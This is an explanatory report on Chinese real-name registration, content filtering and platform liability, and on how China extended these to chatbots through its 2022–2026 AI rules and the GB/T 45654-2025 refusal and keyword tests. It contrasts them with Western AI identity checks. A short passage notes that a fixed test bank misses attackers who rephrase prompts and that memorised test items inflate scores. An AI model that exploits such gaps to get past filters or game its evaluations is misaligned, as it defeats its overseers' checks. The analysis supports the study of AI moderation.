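# Real-name registration and automatic pre-publication filtering in China as a model for moderating AI outputs and agent actions

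## How Chinese platforms combine registered identities, automatic filters and staff review

Real-name registration in mainland China requires social media platforms to tie each account to a verified legal identity before its owner can post, even if other users see only a nickname. The simplest way to verify an identity is with a phone number that a phone company has already matched to an identity card. Platforms also run software on what users write. In pre-publication filtering, this software checks a post before its intended audience receives it and can block, hold or alter it. Employees or contractors review posts before or after they appear. If prohibited material gets through, the state can punish both the platform company and the author.

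Companies that offer AI models use some of the same methods as Chinese platforms. A chatbot's provider, the company that runs the service and answers for it to regulators, can screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and it can require users to identify themselves. Moderation is harder for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, because nobody can take back a purchase the way a moderator deletes a post. Chinese platforms have combined identity checks, filters and reviewers since about 2012, across hundreds of millions of accounts, so designers of AI systems can learn from their record. Chinese filters remove pornography and gambling, but also political speech that the Communist Party finds threatening, whereas AI companies mostly try to block things like help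 with weapons or computer break-ins. Similar systems can serve both purposes, and evidence that they work does not justify how a government uses them.

### The law on names

The Chinese government tried to identify internet users before microblogs existed. In 2003 it ordered internet cafes to collect customers' identification (Lee and Liu, 2016, *Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China*), and in 2005 universities began to require real names on their bulletin boards. Several early attempts failed. Beijing dropped a real-name scheme for bloggers in 2006 after protests from users, news media and technology firms. Hangzhou's legislature passed a real-name rule in early 2009, but the city then decided not to enforce it.

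By the end of 2011 China had 250 million microblog users, many of whom had criticised officials online over events such as the Wenzhou train collision. On 16 December that year Beijing issued pilot rules for microblog companies in the city. *Chinese Authorities Implement Real Name Microblog Regulations* (2012), from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, goes through them article by article. The rules required users to register with authentic identity information. They also required companies to prevent fake accounts, set up a mechanism to verify content, and report suspected crimes to the police. The four big microblog companies, Sina, Sohu, NetEase and Tencent, set a deadline of 16 March 2012, after which users who had not registered their identity could read posts but not write or repost them.

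The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress made real-name registration a national requirement in December 2012. Its decision covered website access, landlines, mobile phones and any service that lets users post information, which Lee and Liu read as taking in most online businesses. In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, added provisions on account names. Platforms had to authenticate users' real identities. According to the legal information site China Justice Observer, they also had to review users' account names, pictures and profiles, and cancel accounts that posed as an institution or a celebrity. In the same year, sellers of SIM cards had to start checking each buyer's ID card with an electronic reader, which is a large part of why a phone number can now be used to identify someone in place of a name.

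Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, adopted in November 2016 and effective from June 2017, gave the duty its present form. Network operators that provide network access, domain names, phone lines, information publication or instant messaging must require users' true identity information and refuse service to anyone who withholds it. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 renumbered the provision as Article 26 without changing its substance. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the current text. The amendment mainly changed other parts of the law, and the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists state support for AI, higher fines and a wider reach over conduct abroad.

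Other users normally see none of this identity information. The CAC's rules for public accounts, in DigiChina's *Internet User Public Account Information Service Management Regulations*, call this "real name back stage, voluntary at the front of the stage". A nickname hides the author from other readers but not from the company or the government. Other users can now see more than they once could. Under CAC rules of 2022, as summarised by China Justice Observer, platforms must show the location of each user's IP address on the account page. Batke and Edelson's *Meatspace*, part of a ChinaFile investigation of Chinese censorship, reports that in 2023 platforms began to display the real names of users with large followings.

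Practice has lagged behind the law throughout. In its annual report for 2025, Sina's microblog company Weibo warned investors that it had not been able to verify all of its users, citing existing user behaviour and unclear procedures among the reasons. It had 567 million monthly users that December, and a little over 100,000 accounts had gone through the state-run online identity service. The warning does not include the number of unverified accounts, and companies write such passages to protect themselves (Sina told investors much the same in 2012). Still, a major platform with strong reasons to comply admitted to a gap nearly fourteen years after the first deadline.

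### One post, from sign-up to deletion

Suppose a woman in Chengdu wants to complain on a microblog about a local hospital. She signs up with her phone number, which can be traced to her through the SIM card register. She then chooses a nickname, a picture and a short bio, which the platform must also check. Under the 2022 rules, platforms must check existing accounts too and suspend users who gave false identities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on the Management of Internet User Account Information*.

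When a user submits a complaint, software checks it. The simpler tool is a keyword list, a set of words or word combinations that trigger a filter. Researchers have reverse-engineered many of these lists. Batke and Edelson describe entries on party leaders, dissidents, the Tiananmen massacre, gambling and pornography, and one that likened the former president Jiang Zemin to a toad. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely content is to belong to a prohibited category. It can flag a sentence that contains no listed word, and someone at the company has to choose the score at which the system acts.

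Most posts are then published. If the platform blocks a post before publication, only its author ever reads it. If the platform holds a post for review, the post stays hidden until a staff member releases or discards it. If the platform deletes a post after publication, some people have already read it and perhaps saved a copy. A held post and a blocked one can look the same to the author, so researchers have had to submit test posts to tell them apart.

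The Cybersecurity Law does not specify which of these a platform should use. On its own, Article 49 requires operators to act only after they discover prohibited information, when they must stop its transmission, delete it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report to the authorities. The CAC's 2020 content rules add "real-time inspections". The rules for comments on news stories are stricter. Cui reports in *New Internet Comment Service Management Regulations Effective December 15, 2022* that platforms must review these comments before they appear, although Weibo has described the same rules to investors more loosely, as a duty to verify commenters and set up systems for review and real-time monitoring. For ordinary posts, companies have considerable freedom to decide how much to check before publication and how much to remove afterwards.

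Weibo had 252 million daily users in December 2025, too many for staff to read every post. In 2021 it reported "100% manual review" on top of machine inspection, but this was for advertisements, which are far fewer than posts and come from paying customers. For everything else, reviewers have to concentrate on what software or other people flag. Platforms must run a channel for complaints, and officials use it too. A 2022 study by sociologists at the University of Macau, quoted by Batke and Edelson, found that staff of local censorship offices reported unwelcome posts one by one through the ordinary "Report" button because they had no power to order a deletion. They might report a post like the hospital complaint, which the platform and Beijing may not care about.

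Different state agencies get information from operators in different ways. Under CSET's text of Article 49, an operator that finds prohibited information must preserve the record and report it to the responsible department, however minor the violation. Article 30 requires operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they investigate crimes or protect national security, and Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The police can therefore obtain the woman's complaint later even if they did not receive it when she posted it, and the registration record gives them her name.

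The arrangement here becomes identity-linked moderation, in which a user's verified identity affects what she may do, what the platform logs about her or what penalties she faces. The mildest penalty is losing the post or the account, though losing an account on an app that also handles payments and shopping can shut a person out of daily life. Harsher penalties include an interview with the local police (users call it being "invited to tea"), fines, detention and sometimes prison. Most people who break the rules face none of these. Batke and Edelson compare enforcement to speed limits in the United States, where nearly everyone drives a little too fast and the police choose whom to stop.

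### Who answers for a miss

A filter produces a false negative, or miss, when it lets a prohibited item through, and a false positive when it blocks a permitted one. Overblocking is the general term for blocking permitted content or actions. Blocking the hospital complaint because it shares a word with a list of protest terms would be a false positive if the complaint was lawful, but no one can say with confidence that it was.

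The CAC's 2020 rules list eleven kinds of "illegal" content that platforms must not transmit, including content that harms "the nation's honor and interests" or demeans heroes and martyrs. They also list nine kinds of "negative" content that platforms must "prevent and resist", from sensational headlines to excessive celebrity gossip. Both lists end with a catch-all category. Regulators seldom explain in advance what a given item covers, and companies don't explain it to users either. Companies have to turn a phrase like "endangering national security" into particular words, scores and instructions for reviewers, and they find out they guessed wrong when a regulator objects.

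Under Article 69 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to stop, delete, record or report prohibited information faces fines of up to RMB 500,000 in ordinary cases, RMB 2 million in serious ones and RMB 10 million where the consequences are exceptionally severe. Responsible managers can be fined up to RMB 1 million. The maximum fine for failing to verify identities is RMB 500,000 under Article 64, the same as in the 2015 draft of the law. In either case the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licences. Judging by the fines alone, the legislature is more concerned about prohibited content than about unverified identities. *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, Fang's Chinese commentary on what the amendment changed and left alone, also highlights platforms' heavier liability for monitoring content and cooperating with regulators.

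Regulators use these powers. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that within months of the law taking effect, the Beijing regulator gave Sina Weibo the heaviest fine available over pornography and ethnic hatred on the platform. Baidu and Tencent also received penalties. In June 2020 the CAC fined Weibo RMB 500,000 for failing to find and remove illegal posts in time, and made it suspend its list of trending searches for a week. The suspension probably hurt a company of that size more than the fine did. Weibo says its past penalties had no material effect on its business.

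At around 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, attackers flooded livestreams on Kuaishou, a short-video platform, with obscene videos, and the company shut its livestreaming portal in response, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). In February 2026 the Beijing regulator fined the company RMB 119.1 million. Although Kuaishou was the victim of the attack, the regulator faulted it for leaving vulnerabilities open and not acting at once to stop the material, according to Cao's *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (2026). The fine was almost twelve times the maximum in Article 69, and the attack came ten days before the amended law took effect. The regulator said only that it had acted in accordance with the law, so the legal basis for the amount remains unclear.

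The Cybersecurity Law has no matching fine for a platform that deletes lawful posts. A company that follows its incentives will therefore set its filters and instruct its reviewers to block borderline posts, whatever its managers think of the rules.

### Parts that a designer could copy separately

China introduced identity checks, filters, reviewers, penalties for users and liability for providers more or less as a package, but most of them can be used separately. An AI company could verify every customer's identity and filter nothing, using its records to trace anyone who causes harm. It could also filter every answer without knowing who its users are, because a keyword list or classifier needs only the text. Reviewers are the expensive part, but Weibo's treatment of advertisements suggests that a company could limit their work to checking every case in a narrow class. For an AI agent,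 that class might be large payments or messages to strangers, which the provider would hold until a person approved them.

Penalties for users are harder to separate from the identity check, because a ban means little to someone who can open another account in a minute. A company can build the identity checks, filter, review team and system of bans itself, but liability requires a state that can fine the company for what it misses. The size of that fine strongly influences how strictly the company runs everything else.

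## How China applied the same rules to generative AI

China has already extended most of this arrangement to chatbots. Between 2022 and 2026, its regulators issued three sets of rules for AI services, and a national standard now sets numerical criteria for how a provider should test its model. Much of the content comes directly from the rules for social media, and some of it fits chatbots awkwardly.

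### Who answers for what a model writes

Chinese regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean technology that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, took effect in January 2023. Much of the text concerns faked faces and voices, but its definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue and therefore covers chatbots.

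Under Article 9, providers must verify users' real identities, for example with a phone number, an ID card number or the state's online identity service. They must not offer "information publication services" to anyone they have not verified. On a microblog, this clearly means that an unregistered user can read but not post. It is less clear whether someone who asks a chatbot a private question has published anything. A provider could argue that the ban allows unverified private use, but the general duty to verify users makes that argument risky.

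Article 10 requires providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, using software or staff. They must also maintain a "pool of characteristics" for recognising illegal and negative content, keep logs, and report what they find to the authorities. They can warn users who break the rules, restrict their functions, suspend their service or close their accounts. Unlike a microblog company, which only has to check the post, a chatbot provider has to check the question and the answer separately, because a harmless question can produce a prohibited answer.

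The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. The draft would have made providers ask users to register their real identities, but the Library of Congress reports that the final version dropped this clause, along with a fine of up to RMB 100,000. Providers still had to verify chatbot users' identities because the deep synthesis provisions stayed in force. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide to newer rules by the law firm Latham & Watkins, still lists identity verification under those provisions among a provider's duties. The interim measures also forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or to "illegally retain" records that identify a user, which still allows them to keep the logs that other rules require.

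The largest change is that Article 9 of the measures, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". When the woman in Chengdu complains about her hospital on a microblog, she is the author and the platform hosts her post. If a chatbot writes the complaint for her, its provider is also in the author's position and can hardly argue that it merely hosted someone else's text.

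When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, report it and correct the model through further training. This training requirement has no equivalent on social media, where deleting a post does not change how its author writes the next one. Users are still answerable for their own conduct, and a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activities must act against that person, keep the records and report to the authorities.

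The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory or company that uses a model internally. Selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service.

### Filing and the app stores

Article 17 of the interim measures requires a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. The phrase is vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot.

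The Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains the filing procedures. Algorithm filing is compulsory, but a provider has ten working days after its service starts to complete it. Large-model filing comes before launch. The provincial internet office passes the application to the CAC, which publishes the filing numbers of the models that pass. A company that builds its product on another company's filed model registers the product instead. Large-model filing is the closest of these procedures to a licence, and it lets the state examine a model before the public uses it, whereas microblog users face no such examination before their first post.

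The deep synthesis provisions give app stores part of the enforcement work by requiring them to check a service's assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a note from the law firm Han Kun, describes an early case. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

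### What the national standard measures

Unlike these rules, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, specifies how often a model may get something wrong. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation of the standard. The drafting organisations included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies that have to pass the standard's tests, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

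The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven involve other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services where mistakes matter more, such as medical information. The list therefore combines political censorship with ordinary consumer protection. An appendix describes the keyword list and question banks that a provider needs for an assessment, and how assessors use them.

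| | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updated | Sample and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | None |
| Questions for testing outputs | 2,000 | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | Monthly | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software; at least 90% acceptable in each check |
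| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | Monthly | 300; at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each subject, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and health | Monthly | 300; at most 5% refused |

The minimums per risk add up to only 2,500 keywords, so a company decides for itself how to fill three quarters of the list.

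A refusal occurs when the model itself declines to answer, rather than when a separate filter blocks the exchange. Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer everything else. The standard therefore gives Chinese providers a numerical limit on one kind of overblocking, which the Cybersecurity Law does not. A model that refused every question would score 100% on the bank of questions it should refuse and fail the bank it should answer. Designers elsewhere could easily copy this pair of tests.

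The test has a weakness if the provider writes its own questions, since twenty questions about the political system could all be about how many delegates sit in the National People's Congress. The test also counts only refusals, so a model that recited an official line would presumably pass. Outside audits of DeepSeek, discussed later under overblocking, examine the content of the answers.

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, which partly explains why it looks low for a government that fines platforms over individual posts. The provider then adds keyword lists and classifiers, so users should see fewer bad answers than appear in the test. But the standard has no pass mark for the filter. Assessors read the provider's technical documents to confirm that it screens users' input. They do not measure how much it misses or how often it blocks something permitted, which are the most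 important figures for judging the service as a whole.

Filtering also starts much earlier than it can on a microblog, with the training data. Providers must sample each source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must then filter all the data they keep. When assessors check 4,000 items by hand, at least 96% must be acceptable.

Once the service is running, the provider must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect prohibited input. It must also announce a rule for suspending users who enter such material too many times in a row or in one day, with both limits set by the provider. Users can therefore be suspended for questions that the model refused to answer and nobody else saw. As with a ban on a microblog, a suspension does little unless the provider checks users' identities.

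Providers must also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The staff's listed duties include following national policy, analysing complaints and improving the quality and safety of outputs. They are not required to read answers before users do, which would be impractical for a product that replies in seconds. Their job is closer to maintaining the filter than to the item-by-item review that Weibo described for advertisements.

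The standard also covers models that run on a phone or laptop. The device must check generated content with a keyword list or similar technology and keep safety logs, which it can upload when it connects to the network or export locally. While online, it must receive regular keyword list updates. Running a model locally normally keeps conversations private from the provider, but the logging requirement removes some of that privacy.

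### What a pass can show

Suppose assessors put 1,000 questions to a model and judge 900 of the answers acceptable, which is exactly the pass mark. If the questions are a random sample of all questions of that kind, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%, so the model's true rate may well be below the pass mark. A single test of this size can catch a clearly bad model, but it can't reliably show whether a model near the pass mark is above or below it. A model with a true rate of 90% passes about half the time, one at 88% about 3% of the time, and one at 92% about 99% of the time.

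The interval is slightly narrower if it only estimates how the model would do on the provider's own question bank. With the minimum of 2,000 questions, the sample is half the bank, and the range shrinks to roughly 88.7% to 91.3%. Users also ask questions that are not in the bank, and this narrower range does not cover them.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)^1,000 chance of answering 1,000 independent questions without a failure. That chance is still 5% when p is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that received a million such questions a day would give about 3,000 unacceptable answers daily. The failure rate should be lower in ordinary use, because most questions are about everyday subjects such as cooking or homework. It may be higher when determined attackers use the service, since they can rephrase a question until it works, and a fixed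 set of questions does not test for this.

The refusal tests are smaller and less precise. A model that refuses 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse meets the 95% requirement, but its true refusal rate could be about 92% to 97%. If it also refuses 15 of the 300 questions it should answer, its true rate of wrongful refusal could be about 3% to 8%.

I would worry more about the averaging than about the sample size, were the designer's concern a single severe harm.

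If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 25 of them. A model could fail every question on four such risks, about 100 in total, and still just meet the pass mark. A company mainly worried about a model helping with weapons would need a separate pass mark for that category.

The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If the same questions appear in the assessment, this can inflate the score, which then partly reflects memorization. Software checks of outputs can also inflate the score because they miss anything that tools such as keywords and classifiers fail to detect, so human checks are better evidence.

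### Recommended on paper

The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and a sales catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as one. Its appendices with the list of risks and the test methods are labelled "for reference". By contrast, the deep synthesis provisions, the interim measures and the duty to file are binding.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because the standard, according to its introduction, supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company could in theory prove its model safe another way, but it has little reason to try when the officials handling its application have a ready-made set of tests. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, calls compliance a de facto obligation once regulators refer to such a standard in enforcement.

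CSET described a February 2024 predecessor of the final standard as a set of processes that Chinese AI companies "must adopt". It was more doubtful in its note on the final standard, saying it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China. The doubt seems most justified for duties that continue after launch. A regulator can ask for test results before it grants a filing number, but checking from outside whether a company updates its keyword list every week is much harder.

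### Companions and the July 2026 withdrawals

The newest rules cover AI services that provide sustained emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, and educational and research tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

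According to Latham & Watkins, users must give providers their age and a guardian or emergency contact, not just a name or phone number. If a user shows signs of suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and promptly reach that contact. Providers can therefore use the identity record to get help to someone in danger, whereas on a microblog it mainly helps the authorities find someone who broke the rules. The requirement is also more intrusive, because providers have to monitor private conversations for signs of distress.

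Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules, providers must also give users a way to complain about these measures, which matters for adults mistaken for minors.

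The rules also forbid providers from catering to users so heavily that the users become emotionally dependent. An ordinary filter is poorly suited to enforcing this because it checks one message at a time. A companion that writes "I missed you" has said nothing prohibited, and any harm comes from months of such messages. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and warn those who show signs of dependence. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) points out that the required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. It may appear only indirectly, for instance in data on how long people use the service.

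A provider must submit an assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, when it adds relevant features, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations carry fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000, or up to RMB 200,000 if they harm someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a large company, unlike an order to stop the service.

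Before the rules took effect, China's two largest consumer AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao (about 345 million monthly users in March 2026) and Alibaba's Qwen (about 166 million), withdrew their custom agents. These were mostly chatbots with a fixed persona, unlike the action-taking AI agents for which China has separate identity standards. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao told users on 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Chen quotes no reason from Qwen, which announced a day later that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July.

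Outside observers have mostly attributed the withdrawals to the new rules. Just Security argues that the term "sustained emotional interaction" is unclear and that the rules leave much of the judgement to providers, who responded by removing personas and keeping their general assistants. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. Chinese legal scholars have also criticised the definitions. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, call for clearer concepts and a clearer account of which companies the rules regulate.

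*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer with a more mixed explanation. He thought the companies wanted to improve compliance and prevent abuse by third parties, but also to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Regulators were active at the time. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet office announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms.

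Given the timing, compliance was probably the main reason, though neither company has confirmed it. If so, the companies removed more than the rules required. Their agents included tutors and task assistants as well as companions, and the rules exempt educational and work tools without sustained emotional interaction. The companies would have overblocked a whole product feature for the same reasons that platforms delete borderline posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that users protested over lost chat histories, and according to Just Security, some people were mourning personas modelled on dead relatives.

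Companion chatbots remained available in China. Smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July states only that the app "may" require age verification. In theory, registration with a phone or ID number reveals which users are minors, but Just Security notes that children can register with an adult's number.

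## Verifying who the user is

A designer of identity checks has four choices. The check can cover every user or only those who want a risky function. The provider can run the check or leave it to a phone carrier, a contractor or the state. Afterwards, the provider can keep a copy of the document, a phone number or only a record that the user passed. Passing can unlock the whole service or just part of it.

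Under rules China settled in the 2010s, everyone who wants to post online must verify their identity. Phone carriers do most of the checking, the platform keeps a phone number, and the user gains permission to post. A service run by the police ministry is now changing who checks and what the platform keeps. Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the Chinese model mainly in whom they check and what the user gains by verifying.

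### An identity check in a phone shop

In China, the mobile carrier usually verifies a user's identity by checking their ID card when they buy a SIM card, before they have chosen a platform. Since December 2019, the carrier has also had to scan the buyer's face (Fortune, 2019). When the woman in Chengdu later opens her microblog account, she enters her number and then the code the platform texts her. The platform learns only that she controls the number. If the police want her name, they can ask the platform for the number and the carrier for its owner.

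Verifying users with a code texted to their phones is cheap, and the platform handles very little personal information, as Ju (2024) points out in *Blocked by Numbers*. But it depends on the carriers' records, which were incomplete even by the government's account. A government spokesperson claimed in 2016 that carriers had linked 92% of SIM cards to identity information. The code also shows only that someone has the phone, and it doesn't stop people from renting or stealing accounts that have already been verified.

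Some companies therefore ask for more. The research group China Media Project found that companies interpreted the 2017 law differently. Some asked for a name and phone number, others also asked for an ID number, and Huawei's cloud software asked for a face scan. Companies could check phone numbers against official identity records through a platform built by the police ministry. According to Ju, the platform handled about 15 million checks a day in 2020. Many companies ended up holding a lot of user data, even though verifying users by phone requires little.

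### The state-run identity service

In June 2023 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, began piloting a service that verifies a person's identity once for many platforms. The rules governing the service, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025.

*国家网络身份证申领流程及操作步骤*, a China University of Petroleum guide for students, describes enrolment screen by screen. The student downloads the ministry's app, selects a type of identity document and holds the identity card against the back of the phone, which reads the card's chip by short-range radio (NFC). The app then scans the student's face and compares it with the photo on the document. The student enters a phone number registered in their own name, confirms it with a texted code and sets an eight-digit passcode. Students whose phones cannot read the chip can enrol on a relative's phone, then activate the credential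 on their own with two more face scans.

The service issues each person an "internet code" and an "internet certificate" (the English terms used in Wang (2025), *New measure to ensure online safety*). The code is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person without containing their name or ID number in readable form. The certificate carries the code, and users present it when a platform needs to verify them.

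Suppose the woman in Chengdu logs in to her microblog this way. The platform sends a request to the state service, which checks her certificate. Under Article 8 of the measures, the service returns only the result. If a law requires the platform to hold her identity details, the service can pass them on with her consent, but no more than necessary. Under Article 7, once she has been verified, the platform may not demand her name or ID number in plain text unless a law requires it or she agrees. The service may also tell a platform that a user is a minor, which could help companion apps that have to treat children differently.

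The state learns more than the platform does. It has the user's identity document, face and phone number from enrolment. It also receives each authentication request, so it could record which services she uses and when. The measures limit the service to information it needs for authentication and forbid it to use the data for anything else without her consent, but other laws can override both this ban and the duty to inform her. The measures set no fixed period for keeping records of checks. Her posts stay with the platform, where the police can already get them. With the state service, the police would no longer need a carrier's records to identify the account holder.

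A platform that receives only a "yes" cannot tell whether a new user is someone it banned last week, which makes it harder to make bans last. To fix this, the checker could also send a pseudonym that would stay the same whenever a person registered with one platform but differ between platforms, so that companies could not match their records. The Chinese measures do not mention such pseudonyms.

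### Forty million users out of a billion

Enrolment has grown quickly from a small base. In May 2025 the service had 6 million enrolled users and had carried out 12.5 million checks, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). By July 2026 it had 40 million users and had carried out 280 million checks, according to *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年*, a first-year review by the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau (2026). More than 530 apps and websites had connected to the service, and WeChat, Weibo, Taobao, Douyin and other big platforms offered it as a one-tap login.

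China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), so only about 3.6% had enrolled. At its 2020 rate, the ministry's older platform would have handled 280 million checks in under three weeks. Weibo's count of just over 100,000 accounts also suggests that users seldom choose the new login when they have a working phone number.

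The government is promoting the service. By the bureau's count, 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention it, eight of them from the service's first year, and some encourage organisations to use it over other methods.

### Privacy from whom?

Chinese officials present the service as a privacy measure. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University's AI institute, makes the technical case in *什么是网号、网证？*, an explainer from Yangcheng Evening News (2026). Zheng says the code contains no personal information, platforms may not record the data, and each authentication works only once, so a thief gains nothing by copying it.

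Two human rights groups, Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19, argued the opposite while the rules were still a draft, in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025). They said the app's database holds ID numbers and photos, so the authorities can easily identify people and follow them across platforms. They doubted that enrolment would stay voluntary, because the draft told many government departments to promote it. They also objected to the exemption for confidential matters, under which the state need not tell people how it uses their data.

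Officials mostly mean privacy from companies, while critics mostly mean privacy from the state. The measures do reduce how much data a platform needs to hold, but the service offers no privacy from the state. Xinhua's claim that it can verify identities "anonymously" is therefore true only with respect to platforms. The identity service handles logins, not posts, so the critics overstate their case when they write that users give the government access to their "entire digital trail". Still, a record of which services a journalist or an activist uses, and when, can reveal a good deal about them.

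The groups' most serious warning is about revocation. Someone banned from Weibo can still use other platforms, but if people used one certificate to log in to all of them, an official could shut someone out of every platform by cancelling it. The final measures contain no power to cancel a certificate as a punishment. They also require government departments to keep other ways of proving identity, and platforms to give equal service to people who use those. Losing a certificate today would therefore be a nuisance for most people. The groups were describing a future in which the certificate had replaced the other options, which neither the measures nor the current numbers rule out.

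In November 2026 the CAC, the police ministry, the central bank and eight other bodies (People's Daily Online, 2026) published provisions on "distributed digital identity", which take effect on 1 March 2027. According to *New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (Chinese Human Rights Defenders, 2026), applicants will verify themselves through the existing service or another government channel, then receive a permanent identifier on a blockchain run by a CAC-authorised operator. A blockchain is a shared record whose entries are extremely hard to erase. The provisions encourage links to tax, transport, customs, digital currency and platform logins. Use is voluntary, as with the existing service. But the more of a person's life depends on one identifier, the more harm an official could do by blocking it, and the group found no provision for independent oversight.

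Little of this debate took place on Chinese platforms. According to the two groups, Weibo suspended the account of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had written that the draft's real purpose was to control people's behaviour online. The groups say Weibo also permanently suspended a philosophy professor who had written a critical essay, and blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID".

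### AI companies that check some users

Anthropic has asked some users of its Claude models for identity documents since April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask when users try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number.

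A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and not to train models. As in the Chinese phone route, another company holds the user's name. But Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses the data and how long it keeps it, whereas a microblog company has no such control over a phone carrier.

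OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity relaxes some filters for users and organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The same request, such as finding a flaw in a program and showing how to exploit it, can come from a defender or an attacker. The programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, it has two tiers, and what each allows depends on the model.

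| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | As Blue |
| Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Not included | Available to all approved organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not included | Needs a further approval for the model |

Individuals also verify their identity through Persona. The check covers a government ID, bank-style "know your customer" checks, and signals such as the state of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to get a key. The ID check ties the account to a person on the day of the check, and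 the key makes it more likely that the same person is logging in a month later. A Chinese phone number partly serves both purposes, but less reliably.

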